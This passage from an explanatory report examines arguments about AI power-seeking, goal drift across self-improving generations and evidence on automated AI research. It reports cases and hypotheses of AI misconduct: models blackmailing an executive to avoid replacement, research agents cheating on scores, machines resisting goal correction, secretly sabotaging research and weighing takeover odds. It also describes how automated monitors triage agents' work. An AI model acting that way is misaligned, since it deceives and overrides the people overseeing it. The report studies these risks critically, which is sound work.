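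Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real goals by shuffling them. He would be glad to help an old lady across the street, and he would hate to rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffle his values among these four acts, three in four of the resulting versions of him favour a crime, just as three in four favoured staying on. Nobody would conclude that he had narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. He thinks a random shuffle wouldn't determine the goals of a superintelligence either, if it could learn about morality, even imperfectly and from imperfect training.

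Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say we should expect a goal to reward power-seeking if we know nothing else about it, but that in practice we know designers usually try to choose a good one. They think goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on how well developers can control which goals their machines end up with, and the theorem doesn't address that.

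It also doesn't show that a machine would take power away from anyone. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, a machine that wanted to save the whales would gain power by putting itself in a better position to save them. They conjecture that their optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say nobody yet understands formally whether or when this would happen.

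### When power is worth the trouble

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal was to bring you some milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something you don't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is making an assumption about what the machine wants. This seems only half right, because the size of the downsides also depends on the machine's abilities, which an intelligence explosion would increase. For example, its abilities determine whether making a billion dollars takes an afternoon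 or a lifetime, even though how much it minds losing that time depends on its desires.

Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would be biased towards keeping its present desires, having more choices later and leaving less to chance, but not towards survival, greater intelligence, new technology or more resources.

Random desires favour leaving less to chance. Suppose a machine has three options, one of which leads to a certain outcome, while each of the others is a coin toss between two further outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of two outcomes' values, so it is less likely than the value of a certain outcome to be very high or very low. If the machine's desires for the five outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.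 With no bias, each option would be best a third of the time, so the effect is fairly small. Gallow thinks the biases he finds "at best weakly support" Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

But reasoning from random desires may be no more reliable when its conclusion is reassuring, since developers won't pick goals at random. Bales and colleagues therefore advise both sides to pay more attention to which goals real systems are likely to have. They also note that people might deliberately build machines that seek power, and instrumental convergence wouldn't be needed to explain why those machines sought it.

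Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is more truth in the idea that capable machines would tend to seek power. He treats power as the range of gambles an agent can choose from, where a gamble assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would run at least a small risk to reach it.

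This supports a preference for survival. A machine that stays on can usually get any result it would have got by being off, because it can choose to do nothing. So with a little idealisation, staying on adds options and removes none. Most real choices add some options and remove others. Somebody who becomes president, for example, gains many options but loses the option of a quiet private life. In such cases, we often can't predict from Tarsney's results what an agent with unknown goals would choose.

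He proves that no definition of power could fill every such gap, because different goals call for different kinds of power. As an example, he compares two positions a machine could be in, with four possible outcomes. In one, the machine can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest with 1/6 each.

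| The machine's goal | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one bad outcome | 100% chance of success | 83% |
| Get one good outcome | 33% | 50% |

Unless we know something about the machine's goals, we can't say which position it would prefer.

A machine that could bring about any outcome it liked wouldn't face this choice. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence better predicts the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than of agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky. An intelligence explosion might give a machine that chance, especially if it brought a decisive strategic advantage.

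Even then, the machine would have to compare a power grab with its alternatives. Suppose total power is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt 0, and carrying on as before 0.9. It should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 90%. If carrying on is worth only 0.2, a 21% chance is enough. A contented machine would therefore be safer than a frustrated one with the same abilities, as long as neither objected to the act of taking power itself. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

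### Enough power to rule people

Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes his employer will keep paying him every month. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people try to rule the world, partly, he thinks, because most of us don't find the idea attractive. The step from ordinary power-seeking to the subjection of humans therefore requires the further claim that machines would seek power on a scale that almost no human does.

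Misalignment might explain why capable machines would seek power, but it would have to be severe. A machine that cared very slightly too much about whether people drank green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't enslave anybody. Thorstad suggests two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough. A machine might care far too little about people losing control of their lives, or it might value something else so much that an amount it could feasibly obtain would outweigh that loss.

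He doubts that developers will build such machines. He tested the language model GPT-4o on an example from Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It replied that it wouldn't do this, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will take instructions too literally, but it shows only how the model replied to a question. The model may still act differently in a situation where causing harm would help it complete a task.

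A machine could also want power on a large scale and fail to get it. Smarter machines would be better at getting it, but people might restrict what they could do, and other machines might oppose them. An agent can also have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could have whatever toppings he asked for. Each has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense, and none has lost anything. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

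### What AI agents have done so far

Experiments with simple systems have produced many unintended goals. Thorstad describes an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded when few looked dry, so it put a bucket over its head. Another system learned to open chests with keys, and when there were plenty of keys it collected those and ignored the chests. That is closer to power-seeking, because keys are a resource. The system collected more keys than it could use, so it wasn't reasoning from a final goal to a means, as instrumental convergence supposes. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple and that more capable ones make such mistakes less often.

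More capable systems have behaved worse. In its *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers harmless business goals and let them handle email for invented companies. In one scenario, a model learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway, which makes Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o less reassuring.

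These figures don't measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The results fit the prediction that agents will protect themselves to achieve their goals. They also fit a more mundane explanation, that models trained on human writing were continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step.

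All of this behaviour occurred without an intelligence explosion, so there is reason to worry about unauthorised action by AI agents whether or not one expects an explosion. None of these cases is evidence that an agent had the final goal of ruling people. That is only mildly comforting, because instrumental convergence is supposed to explain how machines could take power without that goal. How useful power would be for their tasks matters more. An agent translating a letter has little use for more power once it has finished, but an agent told to make a company as profitable as possible could always use more.

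## Whether goals survive repeated self-improvement

Suppose engineers give the first system good goals. In an intelligence explosion, a successor soon replaces that system, and another replaces the successor, so the machine that ends up with power may be fifty generations removed from the one the engineers checked. Chalmers warns that even if we approve of the first system's values, we have no guarantee that we will approve of the last system's. Designers can try to make each system want successors that share its values, but he thinks other values could override that one. In a crisis, for example, a system might need to build a powerful successor immediately to save the world, with no time to get its values right. Building a more intelligent mind might also have effects that neither people nor the machine that built it foresaw.

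The concern here is that redesign itself could make the machines' goals worse, so the first goals need not be bad. It does assume that the machines have goals, that redesign can alter them, that the altered goals will be worse, and that nobody reliably notices and repairs the damage. A machine might improve its goals by moral reasoning, but an accidental change is unlikely to improve them.

### How a small risk adds up

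By Chalmers's arithmetic, about fifty generations of 10% gains multiply an ability a hundredfold. Suppose each generation independently has a 99% chance of keeping the intended goals. The chance that the goals last through all fifty is then 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each generation has a 99.9% chance, the goals have about a 95% chance of lasting. For a 99% chance, the failure rate would have to be no more than about one in 5,000 generations.

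Taking fewer, larger steps wouldn't necessarily help. Seven doublings also multiply an ability more than a hundredfold, and if each had a 0.99 chance of preserving the goals, the chance of preserving them through all seven would be 0.93. But a doubling changes a system much more than a 10% gain does, so it is probably riskier. If each doubling had only a 0.93 chance of preserving the goals, the chance for all seven would be back to about 0.60.

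Real steps might not be independent. If engineers caught and repaired nine out of ten losses before the next generation, a 99% chance of keeping the goals at each step would become 99.9%, and the goals would probably survive. But each system might inherit small faults that make it slightly worse at judging its successor. If the chance of losing the goals started at 1% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point each generation, the goals would have only about a 17% chance of lasting fifty generations.

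A shared fault can also make the total risk smaller than the multiplication suggests. Suppose the 1% risk comes entirely from a possible flaw in a training method that every generation uses. The first generation fails if the flaw exists, and otherwise none do, so the goals have a 99% chance of surviving the whole chain. Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to the truth, and nobody has measured the chance per generation.

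Goals could also fade gradually. A machine that cared 1% less about people than its predecessor would seem almost unchanged, but after fifty such steps its descendant would care roughly 61% as much as the first machine. Engineers who compared each system only with the one before might never notice. They would do better to keep the first system and compare later ones with it, though later systems would eventually do things the first was too simple to understand.

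### Machines that guard their goals

A machine might do much of the work of protecting its goals itself. Omohundro argued that almost all advanced systems would resist changes to their goals, for the same reason that the machine calculating pi would. Bostrom thinks that keeping the same goals is in a sense even more basic than survival for a software agent, since a copy or successor can pursue those goals in its place.

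If they are right, a machine with good goals would help people preserve those goals, and it might check its successor better than any engineer could. Each generation might also be better at checking than the last, so the chance of failure would fall as the explosion went on.

Machines would protect bad goals for the same reason they would protect good ones. Suppose engineers have a 70% chance of giving the first system good goals. If every later generation preserves its goals perfectly, the chance that the fiftieth system has good goals is still 70%, and in the other 30% of cases all fifty systems have a reason to resist correction. Goal protection therefore removes the danger of drift but makes it more important to give the first system good goals.

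Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its own final goals:

- It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals.
- Others might have preferences about its goals, which it could want to satisfy or frustrate.
- It might have a final goal about its goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
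- Part of its goals might take up more memory or processing than it was worth.

The last of these could matter in an explosion. If a machine had a complicated rule about asking people's permission, and nobody had refused permission for years, it might drop the rule to save space. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that a very poor agent might accept payment for altering its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might prefer partly altered goals to complete destruction. An explosion with many competing machines could leave many of them poor or defeated.

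Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that self-improvement would repair bad goals. On their book's website, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* accepts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, though not necessarily in ways people would like.

The arguments so far are about whether a machine would want its successor to have the same goals. Wanting this doesn't ensure it, just as many parents want their children to share their religion and plenty of those children don't. The machine would also have to know how to build a successor with those goals.

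### Trusting a successor that you can't predict

A machine can't predict everything a more capable successor will do, any more than a beginner can predict a chess champion's moves. So it needs a general reason to expect that the successor's actions will be acceptable, whatever they are.

A mathematical proof would be the strongest reason to expect goals to survive repeated self-improvement. Chalmers mentions Yudkowsky's ideal of "provably friendly" AI, in which people could prove that a system would always have benign values, and so would every system it created. Chalmers thinks it is optimistic to expect the first superintelligence to be built this way, but he regards it as an ideal to aim for.

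Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined one difficulty with this ideal in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to *Tiling Agents* on the forum LessWrong, an agent tiles when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The name compares the agents to identical tiles covering a floor.

Imagine a machine that acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that will follow the same rule and use the same axioms. It can't list the successor's future actions, so it has to reason in general terms:

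1. The successor will act only if it has proved from these axioms that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore whatever the successor does will be safe.

The machine can't prove the second step because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which applies to any axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If they prove the statement "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", they also prove P. So if the machine could prove the second step for every claim of the form "this action is safe", it could prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. Axioms that never prove anything false therefore can't prove their own reliability in this general way, a limit called the Löbian obstacle.

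The machine can get round the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger set can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But this works only a limited number of times. If the first machine has axioms of strength 50 and each successor has to drop by one, the fiftieth successor has strength 0 and can't approve a successor of its own. Each machine would also be able to prove less than the one before it, although it was supposed to be more intelligent.

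The obstacle affects machines that require certainty. Mathematicians trust their axioms without having proved them reliable, and a machine could similarly accept strong evidence that its successor was safe. But then each generation would carry a small risk, and over fifty generations these risks would compound as before.

Today's developers demand much less than proof. When coding agents edit their own code, the usual approach is to favour changes that raise their scores on programming tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score is an imperfect guide to how well it can keep improving itself. The score is an even weaker guide to whether the agent's goals have changed.

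### Why a machine might refuse to improve itself

A machine might not build a successor if it can't be sure of the successor's goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) applies the standard argument about human extinction to machines. If people should fear building something more capable whose goals they can't control, then a machine should fear it too. It would then have a motive not to continue, and Chalmers thinks motives of this kind are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

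A machine that copies its goals into its successor may still end up with a rival. Salib considers a machine whose training rewarded it for making paperclips. If the successor gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself, it will compete with the original machine and be more capable. Giving both machines credit for every paperclip may not help either, because a machine may not value what its training rewarded. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, but people came to value food and sex for their own sake, and kept doing so after they learned about evolution.

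Suppose the first machine learned to make paperclips by bending wire and now values bending wire. It builds a successor, and the same training leads the successor to discover that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, and to value casting. The factory's output rises, which pleases its owner, but the successor will take all the wire, leaving none for the first machine to bend.

An AI couldn't safely try a small change to itself and undo it if its goals began to shift. Salib points out that the altered AI would try to protect its new goals rather than restore the old ones, which would make the shift permanent.

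Whether machines stop therefore depends on the order in which they learn to improve themselves, recognise the danger, and align a successor. Salib thinks they will most likely recognise the danger first and learn to align a successor last, because ordinary filmgoers can grasp the danger, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, machines would have no reason to stop, but people would probably have solved alignment too.

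Salib's argument is a good answer to the claim that a goal-seeking machine would obviously improve itself whenever it could, but it works only for some machines and some kinds of improvement. A machine that didn't care what its successors wanted would have no reason to hold back, and one that did care could still make itself faster without changing how it thinks. Salib replies that better hardware might require conspicuous projects, such as building a chip factory, and that even extra speed could change a machine's priorities. That reply seems less persuasive for a machine that can rent more computers or find a more efficient way to run the same program.

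A machine might also expect its developers to replace it whatever it did. Suppose it thinks a successor of its own design would have a 30% chance of sharing its goals, and the developers' next model a 5% chance. It should refuse to build a successor if it could stay in use forever, but start building one if the developers are going to retire it next month. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models, and treats this as a further reason for machines to obstruct human research. But if machines couldn't obstruct that research, the prospect of being retired would give them a reason to improve themselves.

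Salib's argument applies least well when people direct the repeated improvement. AI systems that do research on their developers' instructions can produce a more capable generation even if none of them wants to. Salib accepts that people could make AI superhuman themselves, for example by letting millions of roughly human-level systems work together. His argument also excludes narrow research tools that have no conception of their own goals.

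Machines that disliked the project could refuse to take part or secretly sabotage it. Salib suggests that they might spoil researchers' data or add bugs to their code, and that this could save people from building a superintelligence. But the machines would then be secretly overruling their makers, and researchers who found the bugs could not easily tell whether they were meant to prevent a catastrophe or help bring one about.

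### A preference for wolves

If AI systems help to train their successors, they might pass on traits that nobody chose. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines. Researchers tell one model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then train a second model on the rest. When they ask the second model about its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, even though the answers it was trained on contain only numbers.

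Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on a training method called LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when the addition was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. In one experiment with a preference for wolves, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, this rose to 50.4% with the same system prompt as in training, but only to 12.9% without one.

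These results make the hidden channel a less likely way for goals to drift through fifty generations of full retraining. But Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small models, while the original experiments found the effect reliably in OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains such versions, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies. An unreliable channel could also make testing harder, because a trait that appears only after a particular system prompt is easy to miss if testers use a different one.

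### Letting AI align AI

Automated research could also correct drift. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five AI agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to fix one bad behaviour at a time in a small model. The ten behaviours included deception, flattery and power-seeking. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They couldn't train the small model to copy a better one.

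In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the behaviours, they compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers. The best automated method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't quite fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because each researcher submitted an idea without a chance to test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

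Another experiment came closer to a step in an intelligence explosion. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full training scored 72%.

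That is encouraging, but these scores measure ten known kinds of bad behaviour, not the probability that a model has the intended goals, so we can't use them in the calculation about fifty generations. Sonnet 5 was also optimising the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues then reported. And the gap in ability between the two models was small, so the experiment provides little evidence about aligning a successor far more intelligent than its teacher.

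The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Mostly they resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from this cheating. However, Opus 4.8 both did the research and made the final decision about which suspicious attempts were cheating. If it has a blind spot, that would affect both the research and the check, so a fault could pass from one generation to the next without anybody noticing.

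Lermen argues that automation will speed up research on AI's abilities more than alignment research, partly because honesty is much harder to score than programming. Alignment researchers also have to answer questions that no test can settle, such as what a system should do when two people it works for want incompatible things.

Chen and colleagues show that some alignment research can be automated too, if someone has already worked out how to measure the problem. But they partly agree with Lermen. They expect some of the harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment will take much longer than half an hour. They also point out that new or rare failures may have no test. Alignment may therefore keep improving, but more slowly than ability.

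If automated AI development outpaces alignment research, each new generation will receive less of the checking it needs. A developer could prevent this by holding back each generation until alignment research caught up, but it would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive, and its rivals might not wait.

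## How fast the improvement loop runs, and how far people direct it

AI research could speed up enormously while people still chose every project, and machines could run the research themselves without making it any faster. Concerns about limited foresight, slow lawmaking and research output that nobody reads depend mostly on speed, while concerns about bad or drifting goals depend more on how much the machines decide. By late 2026 there was evidence about both, though most came from the companies doing the research.

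### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing as fast as an explosion requires, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and each later one takes more work. For example, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion by the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.

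His example closest to AI is the computer chip. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. On average, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before.

Suppose AI ability gets harder to improve at the same rate, and the first doubling takes two years. The time needed for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold gain, depends on how much each doubling adds to the research effort:

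| Effect of each doubling on research effort | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 39 years |
| Adds 10% | 24 years |
| Doubles it | Under 5 years |

Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher, so using machines as researchers can't remove it. Progress still speeds up if each generation adds more to the research effort than the next one needs, which in this example is 14%.

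Chalmers expects returns to stay steady or even increase, because a modest advantage in ability already seems to make a great difference to what people can design. That may be true of people working on the same problem, but Thorstad's evidence is about problems that get harder as people solve them. We can't tell from either observation which effect would be stronger in AI research.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Growth that accelerates for a while also often levels off. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated past growth in world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026.

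### Twice the pace in a year

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Engineers were also shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Neither figure measures research progress, since more code doesn't necessarily contain proportionally more good ideas. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, have written nearly all machine code for decades, but people still direct the software industry.

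Better evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

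Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may be much too high. Even if it were accurate, the overall pace of work could have risen much less. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run, took as long as ever, the work as a whole would go only about 1.85 times as fast. However, METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

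Outsiders can't fully check these results. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot. He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster. The second reason is respectable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement and on data Anthropic chose to share.

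A doubling is far less than the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, but it already matters for slow institutions. If AI in general improved at 1.9 times its former rate and legislatures worked no faster, a law that took five years to pass would span nine and a half years of AI progress at the old pace. This concern doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because the delay would be a problem even if the pace rose no further.

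### Whether the loop sustains itself

A single boost to researchers from AI could double the pace of progress, which would then stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when progress would keep accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI can keep progress speeding up without growth in the number of researchers, the supply of chips or any other outside input.

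Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It can be put in three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a model needs to reach a given ability. It has roughly tripled each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. Keeping up the pace therefore seems to take twice the effort each time efficiency doubles.
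2. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. For AI to keep up the pace by itself, those 4.5 points have to double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at about 15% more effort per point.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, so 4.5 points would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. On these figures, each round of the loop would produce a smaller improvement than the last, and progress would slow unless companies kept adding people and chips.

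This rough estimate supports Thorstad. If it is right, the difficulty of improving AI algorithms rises much faster than it did for chips, although the two figures measure research effort differently. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put AI further below the threshold, but they also think the return per point has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them write that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

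METR's November results make that possibility harder to dismiss. The staff reported a twelvefold gain from the newest model, about twice what they had reported a few months earlier from its predecessor, Mythos 5. A doubling of research effort would pass the 15% threshold if fewer than five points separated the two models. However, researchers who do their own work twice as fast don't double the research effort, because experiments also need chips.

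The feedback might also be stronger across the industry than inside any one company. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones, and below 1 the effect dies away. Suppose each improvement at a company leads to another 0.7 times as large in its own next model, and to one 0.2 times as large at each of two rivals that learn from it. The total is 1.1, so the three companies together could sustain the process even though none could alone. McCandlish's reason for secrecy makes sense under this model, since sharing methods might push the number above 1.

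Even a self-sustaining loop needn't produce sudden growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time per generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, the fifty generations of 10% gains that Chalmers's arithmetic requires for a hundredfold increase would take more than four years. People would have far more time to react than if it took a weekend, though not much time to pass legislation.

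The acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely, at least at first, in work where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then get rapidly better at making AI without getting much better at medicine or politics, and society would have less to adapt to. Some parts of AI research also have limited room for improvement. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, however capable the AI working on it.

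Experiments on the loop are still small. In July 2026 the start-up Weco announced that an AI agent had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version human engineers had tuned for two years. The pseudonymous technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) describes this run in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* and explains that such a process would be recursive only if each round made the system better at carrying out the next. According to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), the run produced seven successively better versions, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has shown that they were better at making improvements.

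Wen (2026) surveys self-improvement experiments in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds a few limited settings in which systems improved how they produced later changes. None of them established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Who decides what to try next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement more narrowly than most writers do, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". In September, the company said that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

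IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated its internal AI research and development work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The share of work at that level rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and Claude, and none of it reached level 5.

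Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude studied how staff did them. A separate Claude model assigned the levels. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in a project, both models may do so. A share of the work also doesn't show who made the important choices. For example, three people might decide in an afternoon what kind of model to train next, and that decision might matter more than a thousand bug fixes.

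OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's priorities. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its description of the intern fits this report's definition of recursive self-improvement, but not Anthropic's stricter one.

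OpenAI also scores its models on their ability to help improve AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% in July, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. As 虎嗅网 points out, OpenAI hasn't published the full set of tasks or their weights, so outsiders can't tell how much progress toward any goal a score of 57.9% represents.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its successors (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organisation RAND, October 2026). In November, METR similarly found that people remained in control at Anthropic and used AI mostly as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

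As long as people choose the projects, a machine can't give its successor different goals simply by deciding to. The successor would end up with different goals only if the machine deceived its supervisors, or passed the goals on by accident and nobody noticed.

But supervision can become a formality. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and pass roughly the 50 most serious, or one in 2,000, to a person. That may be a sensible use of people's time if the monitors rank the records well. But if the monitors miss the same kinds of problems as the agents, people will review the wrong records.

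Two dangers could arise without a machine being officially in charge. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents already have a trusted insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, and that someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems. According to The Decoder, Anthropic fears that under full self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment could compound, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

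Having people direct AI development doesn't help much with the concerns about speed or concentrated power. Anthropic describes a future in which AI does most of the development while people still set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This could concentrate power because the company wouldn't need the other 99,900 people, who might have refused to take part in something illegal.

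### What researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many expected AI to progress from coding assistant to collaborator, and eventually to complete whole research projects alone.

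After that their predictions diverged. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, since they use systems that nobody else has seen, but they may also have absorbed their employers' optimism about the product. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

We also can't infer from these interviews what the whole field thinks. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven didn't take part. They found some participants through their writing on self-improvement or through recommendations. Someone who considers the idea silly is probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it.

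The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Of the 20 people who clearly said whether companies would release AI that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reason for keeping it internal, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten people mentioned that computing power is scarce. One of them estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case companies would do better to use it themselves than to sell it to customers. Those who expected a public release pointed out that companies have to show investors growing revenue.

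One professor expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process by any means. If he is right, people will stop directing the loop because they are slow, whatever the machines' goals. Those goals would then matter much more, turning a concern about human conduct into one about what the machines are trying to do.

The researchers were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response if anyone crosses them. One international statement that Field and colleagues cite would forbid any AI system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". A company could comply by having a manager approve each new generation, however fast the generations came. Almost all of the researchers favoured making companies disclose more, which would at least let outsiders see whether companies were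 doing this.

### Eleven days in September

OpenAI halted parts of its training twice in 2026, so people could evidently still interrupt the loop. In August, the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that this followed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking.

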